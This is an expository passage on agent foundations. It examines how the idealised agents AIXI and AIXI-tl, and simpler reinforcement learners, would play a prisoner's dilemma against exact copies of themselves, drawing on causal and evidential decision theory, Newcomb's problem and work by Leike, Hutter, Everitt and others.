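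A world that contains a second AIXI has to produce that AIXI's moves. If a program could do this correctly for every possible history, we could compute AIXI's policy by running it. AIXI is not computable, so no such program exists. Leike and Hutter use a slightly wider class, which includes any environment whose probabilities a program can approach from below. This doesn't help, because any environment in that class that is certain to keep producing percepts is also computable.

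There is an exception if the agent's life has a fixed last cycle, as in Hutter's one-line formula. Leike and Hutter point out that only finitely many histories then matter, so the policy is a finite table, and every finite table is computable. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the table needs one move for each sequence of opposing moves so far, or 1,023 entries. A program containing the right table would play exactly as AIXI plays, and it is in AIXI's hypothesis class. But unless the table has a shorter description, its prior weight is around $2^{-1023}$, and for 100 rounds the table has about $10^{30}$ entries. There is also no general program that takes the length of the agent's life as input and returns the right table. Even the right table would only list the copy's moves, without recording that AIXI's own calculation produces them.

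Hutter had described AIXI as limit computable, which means that a program can make successive guesses that eventually settle on AIXI's action. Leike and Hutter found that the guesses may never settle when two actions are exactly equally good, because the estimates of their values may keep overtaking each other. They showed that AIXI is at most one level higher in the hierarchy of uncomputable problems, so the guesses would settle for a program that could also consult an oracle about which programs halt.

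A small tolerance removes the problem with ties. Leike and Hutter prove that for any margin $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a limit-computable agent whose expected reward always stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Roughly, this works because a program can be written to change its guess only when another action's estimate leads by more than some margin. Since the estimates converge, the guess eventually stops changing. If the environment is computable, never ends and is already known to the agent, near-optimal play is fully computable.

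For agents with an infinite future, this result requires changing Hutter's definition of value, which counts only the rewards in histories that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues forever without further reward. Hutter's definition gives the second action the higher value. Leike and Hutter instead count every reward the agent receives, which corrects this choice and makes the agent easier to approximate.

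Limit computability does not place the agent in its own hypothesis class, because a limit-computable agent need not be computable. Leike and Hutter show that, for at least one choice of universal machine, every sufficiently close approximation to AIXI is at least as hard to compute as the halting problem. Their other lower bounds also depend on particular machines or environments, so the exact difficulty of computing AIXI is less certain than its uncomputability.

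### AIXI-tl and its time limit

AIXI-tl is an ordinary program, so a world containing two AIXI-tls is computable. But the programs AIXI-tl searches have too little time to run a copy of it. If $l = 20$ and $t = 1{,}000$, AIXI-tl searches programs of up to 20 bits and gives each one 1,000 steps per cycle. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, strings of 20 bits. Running a program for each of them takes about a billion steps per cycle, but a candidate program would have only 1,000 steps in which to run a copy of AIXI-tl.

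Larger limits don't close the gap. If $t$ rises to ten billion, AIXI-tl can run the old version of itself, but it now needs about $10^{16}$ steps per cycle. Raising $l$ widens the gap, because AIXI-tl always needs about $2^l$ times as many steps as $t$ allows.

Legg describes a short program that predicts sequences and has the same structure. After seeing $n$ bits, it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and predicts the next bit using one whose output matches the bits seen. It eventually learns any sequence that some program can generate in fewer than $2^n$ steps for the $n$th bit. At $n = 20$ this limit is about a million steps, while the predictor may need over four trillion. The diagonal argument still produces a spoiler for this predictor, but the spoiler has to run the predictor, so it is too slow to generate any of the sequences that the predictor is guaranteed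 to learn.

No AIXI-tl candidate has time to discover the copy's move by running the copy, but a faster program might produce the same moves another way. In every cycle, AIXI-tl performs the action of one of its candidates. If the same candidate had the highest rating after every possible history, AIXI-tl would behave exactly like that candidate, which by definition needs only 1,000 steps. So the candidates could include a fast, exact model of the copy's behaviour, although none of them could check this by simulating the copy.

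Rob Bensinger argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that AIXI-tl is missing from its own hypothesis space. This is literally true only of an agent that limits the running time of its environment programs. Hutter's AIXI-tl limits only its candidate policies, so the mixture it uses to rate them still includes an environment that runs another AIXI-tl. But the candidate policy choosing a move cannot run the copy to work out what it will do.

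Full AIXI can represent an AIXI-tl opponent because its prior penalises programs for length and not for running time. A program that spends a billion steps on each move has as much weight as a fast one of the same length, so AIXI can learn to predict an AIXI-tl and play the best reply to it. An AIXI-tl with large time and length limits can likewise represent a much smaller AIXI-tl. The clone challenge is hard for both agents because each faces an opponent exactly as powerful as itself.

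### The grain-of-truth problem

Game theorists had met the same difficulty when studying learning. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start a repeated game with beliefs about each other's strategies, update those beliefs by Bayes's rule and always play a best reply. They proved that the players learn to predict each other if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives some probability to the strategy the other actually uses. Their play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

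The condition looks mild, but a player's real strategy is a best reply to that player's own beliefs, and this reply can easily fall outside the set of strategies that the other player considers. Take a prisoner's dilemma of ten rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both players believe that the other is equally likely to be one of two types:

- A defector, who defects in every round.
- A grudger, who cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the game.

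The agent's best reply is to cooperate in round 1. If the other player defects in that round, the agent defects from then on and scores 9 in total. If the other player cooperates, the agent keeps cooperating through round 9 and defects in round 10, for a total of 32. The average is 20.5, whereas opening with defection averages at most 12.

Both players follow this plan, and after seeing the other cooperate in round 1, each is certain of facing a grudger. In round 10 both defect, and each wrongly expects the other to cooperate, because neither gave any weight to the strategy they were both using. Adding this strategy to their beliefs doesn't solve the problem, because with enough weight on it, the best reply is to defect in round 9 instead, which is again a strategy that neither player has considered.

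John Nachbar proved in 1997 that, for a large family of repeated games, if the players' beliefs let them learn a sufficiently varied set of strategies, the best replies to those beliefs lie outside the set. With some narrower beliefs, the best replies stay inside the set. For example, if each player is sure that the other always defects, both defect and both beliefs are correct.

AIXI's class contains every computable strategy, but the best reply to a mixture of all these strategies is AIXI's own policy, which is not computable. Leike and Hutter remark that Bayesian agents typically work well only if the true environment is in their class, and call this a rather weak assumption for AIXI because its class is so large. The assumption is weak when the environment is a maze or a chess program, but false when it contains another AIXI with no fixed lifetime. To avoid this problem, a theory needs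 a class that contains the best replies to its own mixtures. Later theorists built such a class with reflective oracles.

### Cameras and mirrors

People get by without exact models of one another, so perhaps an approximate model of the copy would do for AIXI too.

If the agent only has to predict its copy, its mixture can do almost as well over many rounds as a short program that predicts the copy well. Suppose a 1,000-bit program gives 99 per cent probability to the copy's actual move in every round. The mixture's total loss, measured in bits of surprise, can exceed that program's loss by at most about 1,000 bits, whatever the copy is. Over a million rounds, this is an average of at most about a thousandth of a bit per round.

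Bensinger denies that good prediction would amount to recognition. In *The Problem with AIXI*, he claims that even two physically identical AIXI-type agents could never fully understand each other, and that neither could learn about its own computations by watching the other's. By contrast, a person who sees other people take a drug or suffer brain damage can draw conclusions about a class of beings that includes himself.

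Xia suggests giving the agent a scanner that reports the states of its own transistors. Bensinger replies that AIXI could predict the scanner's output perfectly and still assume that its future actions will follow from its formula, whatever happens to the hardware. Xia also points out that a small program can contain generalisations about larger programs, just as a human brain can think about a galaxy. If understanding its place in the physical world helped an agent predict better, AIXI would eventually give most weight to a program that reasons as that agent does.

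Bensinger argues that AIXI favors a program only for being short and having predicted its percepts. For every program that treats the agent as a physical object, he expects a simpler one to have predicted the percepts equally well so far but to be wrong about events the agent has never experienced, such as damage to itself. A commenter named Cyan expected the program that treats the agent as physical to be shorter, because a program that exempts one lump of matter from the ordinary laws of physics has to specify both the lump and the exemption. Another commenter objected that every program AIXI considers must already single out that lump, because the agent's actions and percepts have to attach to some part of the world it models. None of them compared the lengths of actual programs, and which program is shorter might depend on the universal machine.

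The commenter matheist asked why two identical agents couldn't recognise each other to some extent if they were given cameras, allowed to watch themselves move in front of mirrors, and then put in a room together. Another commenter, cromulented, replied that this wouldn't teach AIXI that it can die, because its twin's destruction is just another input and doesn't end its own stream of percepts. A full model of an AIXI-tl also doesn't fit in an AIXI-tl.

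In response, matheist strengthened the proposal by putting several AIXI-tls in the room and letting each one also read the others' observations and rewards through a cable. After some years, the simplest explanation of everything one machine has seen might be that the same process computes all the machines, including that one. If an anvil then falls on one machine, the others read garbage from its cable and conclude that they should stay away from anvils.

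The size of a full model is not a great obstacle to this version, because the machines need only a shared description of their similarities. If eight machines each take a million bits to describe separately, using one description eight times saves almost seven million bits, so the prior gives the shared description much more weight.

But the saving applies only to what the agent has to predict. It must predict its own camera images and the signals from the other machines, so a shared description of their bodies is useful. It never has to predict its own actions, because every environment program receives them as input, so a program gains nothing by describing the process that chooses them. The commenter who reported Hutter's answer to the mirror claim made the same exception for the agent's actions. An AIXI-tl could therefore learn a great deal from the experiment about machines like itself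 without having any reason to include its own choice among the things the shared process explains.

Other commenters tried to put the agent into its own hypotheses directly. V_V described environment programs that, after a certain point, ignore the agent's actions and hand control to a subroutine that stands in for it. For full AIXI, these subroutines would have to be computable approximations. V_V also suggested giving a modified AIXI-tl its own source code so it could look for copies of itself in its models of the world. This is technically possible because, as another reader noted, any sufficiently powerful programming language allows programs to refer to themselves without a special symbol for "me".

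The modification matters, though, because the original agent can consider a world that contains its source code without connecting that code to the action it is choosing. Bensinger told Cyan that AIXI can entertain every physical hypothesis "but not every indexical hypothesis", meaning a hypothesis about which thing in the world is oneself. His claim about physical hypotheses is too strong, since AIXI's hypothesis class generally excludes physical worlds that contain an AIXI, but the distinction is sound. It also applies to AIXI-tl, which can entertain the hypothesis of a physical world that contains an AIXI-tl.

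### Behaviour without an exact hypothesis

In another scenario from the discussion, AIXI discovers a large computer whose outputs always match its own. The commenter who proposed it thought AIXI might work out that this computer controls its body and test the idea with some harmless modification. Bensinger found this reasonable but expected AIXI to treat the computer as a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot.

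The players' moves also match in the twin prisoner's dilemma, so the copying hypothesis is right in every round. The hypothesis doesn't model a world with two AIXIs, and it would be wrong if something forced one copy to change its move, because the other copy's move would stay the same. But nothing in the game forces such a change, so the agent can predict its twin perfectly without representing it as a copy of itself.

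The usual guarantees assume that the true hypothesis is in the agent's class, so they don't apply here, where it is missing. AIXI may still predict well, as the copying hypothesis shows, but the convergence theorem no longer guarantees this.

AIXI's lack of an exact model of its copy doesn't settle whether it cooperates. Suppose that both copies have defected in every round so far. This history fits both the hypothesis that the other player always matches AIXI's move and the hypothesis that the other player always defects. If the other player matches, cooperating earns 3 in the next round and defecting earns 1. If the other player always defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. AIXI's choice therefore depends on how much weight it gives each hypothesis.

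Even an exact model of its copy wouldn't guarantee that the agent cooperates. If the agent could run the copy to see its move in advance, and treated that move as fixed, it would earn more by defecting whatever the move was.

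## What does the agent do when it plays against its copy?

A player in the twin prisoner's dilemma that knows for certain the other player is its exact copy still has to decide whether to cooperate. Philosophers have disagreed about choices of this kind since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, mostly over which of two rules to use for valuing an action. AIXI's formula looks like one of these rules, but AIXI can act as the other recommends. In repeated play, its choice also depends on what it has learned.

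### Two rules for valuing an action

Causal and evidential decision theory both tell an agent to choose the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. Causal decision theory values an action by what it causes, and evidential decision theory values it by what it is evidence for. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write both rules using a hidden state $s$, which the agent can't observe but which may influence both its action and what follows:

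$$V_{\text{evidential}}(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid a)\sum_{e}P(e\mid s,a)\,u(e)$$

$$V_{\text{causal}}(a)=\sum_{s}P(s)\sum_{e}P(e\mid s,a)\,u(e)$$

Here $e$ is the percept that follows action $a$, and $u(e)$ is its utility. The formulas differ only in the probability of $s$. An evidential agent uses the probability of each state given that it takes action $a$. A causal agent treats its action as set from outside, with everything earlier left unchanged, so it uses the same probabilities for $s$ whichever action it considers.

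In the twin dilemma, $s$ can stand for the program and input that the copies share, which make both cooperate or both defect. An evidential agent cooperates because its copy makes the same choice it does, so it earns 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.

A causal agent starts with some probability $p$ that the shared state leads to cooperation. Cooperating is worth $3p$ and defecting is worth $5p + (1-p) = 1 + 4p$, so defecting is worth more for every $p$. Even if the agent is 90 per cent sure its program cooperates, it defects, because defecting is worth 4.6 and cooperating 2.7. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1.

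An evidential agent can cooperate even if the copy is not exact. If the other player makes the same move with probability $q$, the agent expects $3q$ from cooperating and $q + 5(1-q)$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. A causal agent defects for every value of $q$.

### The case for cooperating

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes posing the dilemma by letter to twenty friends for a magazine column. Each friend sent him a single move, C or D, and he scored it against the other nineteen moves using the usual payoffs in dollars. Each friend would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected, while a lone defector would get $95. He asked them not to consult anyone and to aim only to make as much money as possible.

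Hofstadter had hoped for cooperation. Of the first seven replies he describes, five were defections, and one of the two cooperators had tossed a coin. One defector, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep over the choice but could not justify cooperating. He reasoned that nothing he did would affect the others, so he might as well treat their moves as fixed.

Hofstadter argues that players should cooperate because correct reasoning gives everyone the same answer. Two pupils who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If reasoning alone settles the dilemma, either all rational players cooperate or all defect, and each is better off if all cooperate. Hofstadter calls players who reason this way superrational.

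This can sound as if one player's thoughts magically controlled the others. *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a LessWrong post, quotes Hofstadter's answer that his letter asked players to reason, not to choose freely. He argues that if reasoning leads one rational player to cooperate, it leads all of them to cooperate, without any mysterious causation.

A defector can agree that all rational players move alike and still hold that they all defect. Hofstadter picks cooperation by comparing a world where everyone cooperates with one where everyone defects, but a causal agent denies that it is choosing between those worlds. His argument also depends on the players being rational, which the clone challenge doesn't require, since exact copies think alike even if they share the same mistakes. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* separates rationality from thinking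 alike by giving one version of a similar game to players who know they are all rational, and another to players who know only that they think alike about strange problems.

The philosopher Leslie (1991) goes further and says that a person can "quasi-cause" what an exact double does. In a universe with two matching halves, if the person throws a stone in one half, the double throws one in the other. Leslie concedes that this isn't true causation but considers it just as good for guaranteeing that things get done.

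Leslie took some of this from Lewis (1979), who argues in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two puzzles are one. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the player can take or leave a transparent box that holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expected him to leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise.

Lewis rewrites the prisoner's dilemma with the sums from Newcomb's problem. Each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the *other* prisoner leaves the $1,000 alone. Lewis argues that the other prisoner's choice serves as a real prediction, because the best way to predict someone is to put a replica of him in a replica of his situation and watch what it does. An exact copy is an ideal replica, but a fellow prisoner may be good enough. If value is proportional to money, the evidential calculation for these sums favours leaving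 the $1,000 when the prediction's average reliability exceeds 50.05 per cent. The usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs require a much closer match between the prisoners, because the temptation to defect is larger relative to the gain from cooperation.

Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, holds that the two puzzles are the same only in some cases, and Woodward (2006) rejects the identity in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*. Their objections matter less for exact copies, because the twin dilemma shares the feature that makes Newcomb's problem hard, which is that the agent's move is excellent evidence about something it cannot affect.

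### The case for defecting

Despite his argument, Lewis would defect. He would take the $1,000 however alike the two prisoners were, and however certain they were that they would choose alike. Whether a prisoner gets his million doesn't depend on whether he takes the $1,000, so taking it leaves him $1,000 better off.

The usual reply is that people who reason this way end up poor. Everitt and colleagues agree, holding that a decision procedure should ultimately be judged by whether it wins, meaning that it gets the most utility. Many philosophers accept that the reasoning leaves people poor but still defend it. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses, in which 31.4 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one.

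A better argument for causal agents comes from a case in which evidential reasoning goes wrong. In this case, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also causes unpleasant symptoms. The agent would enjoy petting a kitten it has been handed, but infected people are more likely to pet kittens, so petting is evidence of infection. An evidential agent refuses, even though refusing does not change whether it is infected. It gives up a pleasure to avoid bad news, and a defector can say that cooperating with a copy is the same mistake.

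The comparison is imperfect because the parasite influences the decision from outside, whereas two copies share the whole decision process. But the evidential formula uses only the probability $P(s\mid a)$, which does not distinguish the two cases. Anyone who wants both to pet the kitten and to cooperate with the copy needs a different decision rule.

Causal agents are inconsistent over time. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. A causal agent signs if the predictor has not yet made its prediction. Under the contract, taking only the opaque box is the better choice whatever that box contains, so the predictor fills it and the agent ends up with $700,000. Similarly, a causal agent that expects to be copied would give up almost 2 points to bind itself to cooperate, since both copies would inherit the commitment.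 After the copying, it would refuse the same commitment even if it had to give up no points.

Everitt and colleagues built these examples to extend the rules to agents that act many times. An evidential agent can then treat either its next action or its entire policy as evidence. This distinction doesn't apply to causal agents, because they don't treat their planned actions as evidence. The team programmed all three kinds of agent and got these results.

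| Problem | Evidential, next action | Evidential, whole policy | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | Does not sign, one box | Does not sign, one box | Signs, one box |
| Newcomb with a chance to look inside | Does not look, one box | Does not look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Kitten | Does not pet | Does not pet | Pets |
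| Kitten, with a doctor who can test for and remove the parasite | Sees doctor, does not pet | No doctor, does not pet | Sees doctor, pets |

In the last row, an agent that conditions on its whole policy notes that it would not pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. Once an evidential agent knows what the box contains, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so it takes both boxes. For the same reason, it would defect against a copy whose move it had already seen, and it would prefer not to see that move.

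Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is the final answer. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) makes the related criticism that neither accurately captures the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

### Which rule does AIXI follow?

AIXI looks like a causal agent. If we take the hidden state to be the true environment program, AIXI's fixed weights on programs serve as $P(s)$. It could not use $P(s\mid a)$ instead, because an environment in this theory is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts, as Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

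But a causal agent's choice also depends on $P(e\mid s,a)$, the probabilities inside each program, and a program can let the percept depend on the action in any way. AIXI uses an older formula, in which each action $a$ has a distribution $P_a$ over percepts. Everitt and colleagues point out that it is usually clear what $P_a$ should be when the agent is separate from its environment. When the agent is part of the environment, someone has to decide whether to use causal or evidential probabilities for $P_a$, and the formula works equally well with either.

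Suppose the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect overall, and its move matches the agent's 99 per cent of the time. One model has two hidden states. The other player cooperates in one and defects in the other, and the agent usually makes the same move. Another model has a single state, in which the other player reads the agent's move and copies it with a 1 per cent error rate. Both models assign the same probability to every combination of moves.

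An evidential agent cooperates under either model, since cooperating is worth 2.97 and defecting 1.04. A causal agent makes the same comparison under the single-state model, so it also cooperates. Under the two-state model, it thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, so it values cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3, and defects. Everitt and colleagues prove that if there is only one hidden state, causal agents always agree with evidential agents that condition on the next action. They also show how to turn any model into a single-state model with the same observable probabilities, and say that nobody has a general principle for choosing between such models.

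AIXI can't use the two-state model as it stands. Its mixture includes a program that always cooperates and one that always defects, but AIXI has no way to link them to its own move. AIXI can use the single-state model, which is the copying hypothesis with a few errors. So AIXI reasons causally, but some of the causal hypotheses it considers are false. If the copying hypothesis has enough weight, AIXI makes the same move as an evidential agent.

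The human cooperates for a different reason. Everitt and colleagues note that two agents with the same source code have a *logical* connection, which their causal graphs leave out because it isn't causal, so someone has to add the correlation to the model by hand. Similarly, telling AIXI "the other player is a copy of you" helps only if its past experience or its prior connects such sentences with matching moves. In a true one-shot game, that connection may have to come entirely from the prior.

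Oesterheld (2019) finds that when an overseer rewards each action according to its expected utility, the agent's behaviour depends on the overseer's decision theory as well as the agent's own. The clone challenge avoids this complication because each copy's reward is the payoff it actually earns.

### What repeated play can teach

If the copies play many rounds, each can learn from the other's moves. In this simplified example, the agent considers three hypotheses about the other player and looks one round ahead, whereas AIXI's mixture contains infinitely many programs.

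| Hypothesis | Weight | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying (always matches my move) | $m$ | 3 | 1 |
| Always defects | $d$ | 0 | 1 |
| Always cooperates | $c$ | 3 | 5 |

Cooperating is worth $3m + 3c$ and defecting is worth $m + d + 5c$, so the agent cooperates if $2m > d + 2c$. If both players defect in a round, that rules out "always cooperates", and the agent then cooperates if $m$ is above 1/3. If both cooperate, that rules out "always defects", and the agent then cooperates if $m$ is above 1/2.

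Three different priors lead to three different histories:

- With $m = 0.5$, $d = 0.2$ and $c = 0.3$, the agent compares 1.0 with 0.8 and cooperates. Its copy does too, $m$ rises to 0.625, and they cooperate forever.
- With $m = 0.3$, $d = 0.4$ and $c = 0.3$, it compares 0.6 with 1.0 and defects. Joint defection raises $m$ to about 0.43, so both copies cooperate in the second round. This rules out "always defects", and they cooperate from then on.
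- With $m = 0.2$, $d = 0.6$ and $c = 0.2$, it defects, and $m$ rises only to 0.25. Both copies defect forever.

In the third history, the odds between the copying hypothesis and "always defects" would stay at 1 to 3 even after a million more rounds, because both predict joint defection with certainty. Only a joint change of move could distinguish the two hypotheses, and the agent never changes its move.

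A single change of move is less decisive when the set of hypotheses is richer. A program that defects ten times and then cooperates also fits a switch in round 11, though it needs extra bits to specify the round. If both copies vary their moves using the same random bits, a program that treats the other player's moves as coin tosses loses half its weight relative to the copying hypothesis each round, which shifts the odds by a factor of 1,024 after ten rounds. If the copies use separate random bits, the first mismatch refutes the strict copying hypothesis.

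The agent is more willing to try cooperating when it plans over more rounds. Suppose it has seen only joint defection and has $n$ rounds left. If it tries cooperating and the other player always defects, it loses 1 point once. If the copying hypothesis is right, the agent gains 2 points in each of the $n$ rounds. Trying cooperation is worthwhile if $m$ is above $1/(2n+1)$, which is 1/3 for one round but less than 5 per cent for ten.

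By the same logic, a patient agent has more reason to test defection after a run of joint cooperation, because it would gain 2 points a round if the other player always cooperated. Against a copy, both agents defect in the same round and each loses 2 points. Each learns that the other doesn't always cooperate, and both return to cooperation.

### How much depends on the prior

In this example, patience seems to solve the problem, because an agent that tries cooperating can lose at most 1 point. AIXI considers much worse possibilities. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy, such as "always defect", and describe an environment that behaves like AIXI's ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the policy. Once the agent departs from the policy, the environment never gives reward again. They construct a prior that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight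 of $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is small.

This is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight. But while the agent follows the policy, the punishing environment makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture, so no evidence can lower its weight relative to the mixture's. On a scale where 1 is the maximum reward in every round, departing from the policy is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. AIXI therefore keeps to the policy as long as the ordinary mixture predicts the policy will earn more than $\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

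In the twin dilemma, joint defection earns 1 out of a possible 5, or 0.2 on this scale, and joint cooperation earns 0.6. With a small enough $\varepsilon$, a dogmatic prior for "always defect" makes both copies defect forever, and one for "always cooperate" makes both cooperate forever. For matches of fixed length, Leike and Hutter prove the stronger result that *any* policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior, at least along the histories that the policy itself allows. So we can't say what AIXI does against its copy in ten rounds until someone chooses the universal machine.

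Pareto optimality doesn't determine whether the agent cooperates or defects either, though Hutter had cited it as a merit of AIXI. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so "always defect" and "always cooperate" both qualify.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the universal machines behind dogmatic priors are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short program that translates between the chosen machine and a reference machine doesn't help much, because someone still has to choose the reference machine. The translation for a dogmatic prior can also be short, since its length depends mainly on the policy's complexity, and "always defect" is about as simple as a policy can be.

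A better objection is that the rules of the game don't allow the threat. In a prisoner's dilemma, the other player can only punish by defecting, and a player who defects in return always earns at least 1. An agent certain of the payoffs would have no reason to fear that it would lose all later reward by trying to cooperate once. Organisers can tell AIXI the rules, but it will still give some weight to programs that break them.

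Cooperation, on the other hand, can last if the agent expects a punishment that the rules allow. Suppose the agent is sure that it faces a grudger, which always defects once its opponent has defected. With ten rounds left, the agent expects 30 points from continued cooperation and 14 from defecting throughout. Two copies with this belief might cooperate for most of the match without giving any weight to the copying hypothesis, and they would never find out whether the punishment they expect is real.

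An agent that looks only one round ahead ignores later punishment. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences when its horizon is this short. That doesn't mean it will succeed against a copy, because an agent predicting the next bit of a sequence sees the right answer whatever it guessed, while an agent that defects never sees what the copy would have done if both had cooperated.

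According to Leike and Hutter, all these problems arise because a Bayesian agent that discounts future rewards doesn't explore enough to overcome the bias in its prior. One remedy is to add exploration deliberately, as Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does. In every computable environment, its value approaches the optimum on average, whichever universal machine it uses. But it has to take exploratory actions that it expects will greatly reduce its reward. Identical copies of a deterministic explorer would at least explore in the same rounds, so they would change moves together, which supports the copying hypothesis.

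### When the copies need different moves

The copying hypothesis works because both copies see the same things and need to make the same move. Suppose instead that one copy proposes how to divide ten coins, and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it and leaves them both with nothing. The copies now have different moves to choose from, so the second can't match the first. To make a good offer, the proposer must predict the smallest share it would accept in the other's place.

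Even a small difference between the copies' situations can cause this problem. If the organisers swap the labels on one copy's buttons, the left button means "cooperate" for one copy and "defect" for the other. The copies still run the same program, but they now receive different inputs, so they might not both cooperate. The copying hypothesis can be revised to include a program that translates "left" and "right" into "cooperate" and "defect", but whether the revised hypothesis is true depends on what the agent would do if it saw the other set of labels.

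An environment program receives the agent's actions but not its policy. It would have to calculate what the agent would do after different observations, and no program can calculate AIXI's policy in general.

Repetition offers a partial substitute. If the organisers reassign the labels at random in each round, the agent will eventually have acted under both sets. A short program can then predict that the other player will do what the agent did the last time it saw those labels. This prediction may be very accurate, but it ties the other player's move to the agent's *past* actions, so it gives an agent that looks only one round ahead no reason to cooperate now. A patient agent might still cooperate in order to influence later rounds. The program also can't make this prediction in a situation that arises for the first time, because the agent has not yet acted in it.

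An evidential agent that conditions on its whole policy uses the right kind of evidence, because it considers what it would do in situations that may never arise. But it needs beliefs about its own actions. AIXI lacks these beliefs, but later universal-induction agents have them. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) say in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that the philosophical literature offers little guidance on building agents that learn to cooperate with copies of themselves. They leave complex, asymmetric cases to future work.

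### Learners without hypotheses

Much simpler agents than AIXI can learn to cooperate with a copy. A value-based reinforcement learner keeps a running estimate of the reward that each action brings. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes explores another. If two copies of this learner share all their random bits, they always take the same action, even when exploring. Each finds that cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1, and learns to cooperate without any concept of a copy. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports similar results for basic, unmodified learners, which learned the actions with the highest expected utility in versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

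The result changes when the copies share a policy but not their random bits. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), study environments whose rewards depend both on the agent's action and directly on its policy, the probabilities it assigns to its possible actions. Playing against a copy that draws its own move from the same probabilities is one such environment.

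If the shared policy cooperates with probability $p$, each act of cooperation earns $3p$ on average and each act of defection earns $1 + 4p$. These are the same values as for the causal agent, so defecting again looks better at every $p$. But the policy's average reward is $1 + 3p - p^2$, which rises from 1 when the agent never cooperates to 3 when it always does. The best policy is therefore to always cooperate, even though defection earns more on average in the learner's own experiments.

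Bell and colleagues prove that a learner of this type can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one whose every action is best given that the agent follows that policy. The theorem assumes that the learner eventually almost always chooses the action with the highest estimated value, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. In a symmetric game against one's own policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when two players using it are in a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such policy is to always defect, so the learner cannot settle on cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld therefore describe these learners as behaving more like causal agents, and cite other learning methods that behave more like evidential ones.

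Exploration reveals the benefit of defecting here, because a player that tries defecting probably does so while its copy is still cooperating, and earns 5. In the AIXI example, it revealed the benefit of cooperating, because both copies changed their moves together. If the learner stops exploring, the theorem requires only that all the actions it still takes be equally good. A learner that always cooperates meets this condition, since it takes only one action and never observes the payoff of 5 from defecting.

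A learner that can't settle on cooperation may still cooperate most of the time. Bell and colleagues also studied how often each action occurs in the long run, for learners that almost always take whichever action is their current favourite. If these frequencies converge, every action with a long-run frequency above zero must earn the same reward when the learner takes only that action. Constant cooperation earns 3 and constant defection earns 1, so the learner must end up cooperating in nearly every round or defecting in nearly every round.

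Nearly constant cooperation remains possible, for example when a learner averages its past rewards for each move and currently prefers to cooperate. An occasional experiment with defection earns 5 and may push its average for defection above 3. The learner and its copy then both switch to defection and earn 1 a round until that average falls below 3 again. Each experiment leads to about one extra round of defection, so these extra rounds become rarer as the experiments do. But if the same learner starts out preferring defection, its experiments with cooperation earn 0, and it keeps defecting.

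In other games, the learner may never reach a steady pattern. Bell and colleagues tested learners in a game where Death predicts the agent's policy and waits in Damascus or Aleppo. Escaping earns 10, being caught in Aleppo earns 5, and being caught in Damascus earns nothing. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The learners favored actions that looked better and gradually reduced their randomness, with at least 20,000 runs for each speed of reduction. They reliably found the best policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

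They had less success with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent plays each sign with the same probability as the agent. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Playing the same sign every time guarantees a draw, the best average available. But a learner that always plays rock discovers that paper beats it and switches, then discovers that scissors beats paper. Mixing the signs evenly is ratifiable, but it loses 3 points a round on average. In the plotted runs, a learner that explored 1 per cent of the time kept switching signs, at longer and longer intervals. Bell and colleagues conjecture that such learners never settle in this game, but they have proved this only for a different three-action game that they constructed for the purpose.

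## What other environments exploit the agent's inner workings, and are such tests fair?

In the clone challenge, the other player's behavior depends on the contestant's program because both run the same one. People have since devised worlds that respond to the code in a program's memory, the effort it spends on a decision, or what it would do in situations that never arise. AIXI and AIXI-tl do badly in several of these worlds, but this counts against them only if the tests are fair.

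### The precommitment game

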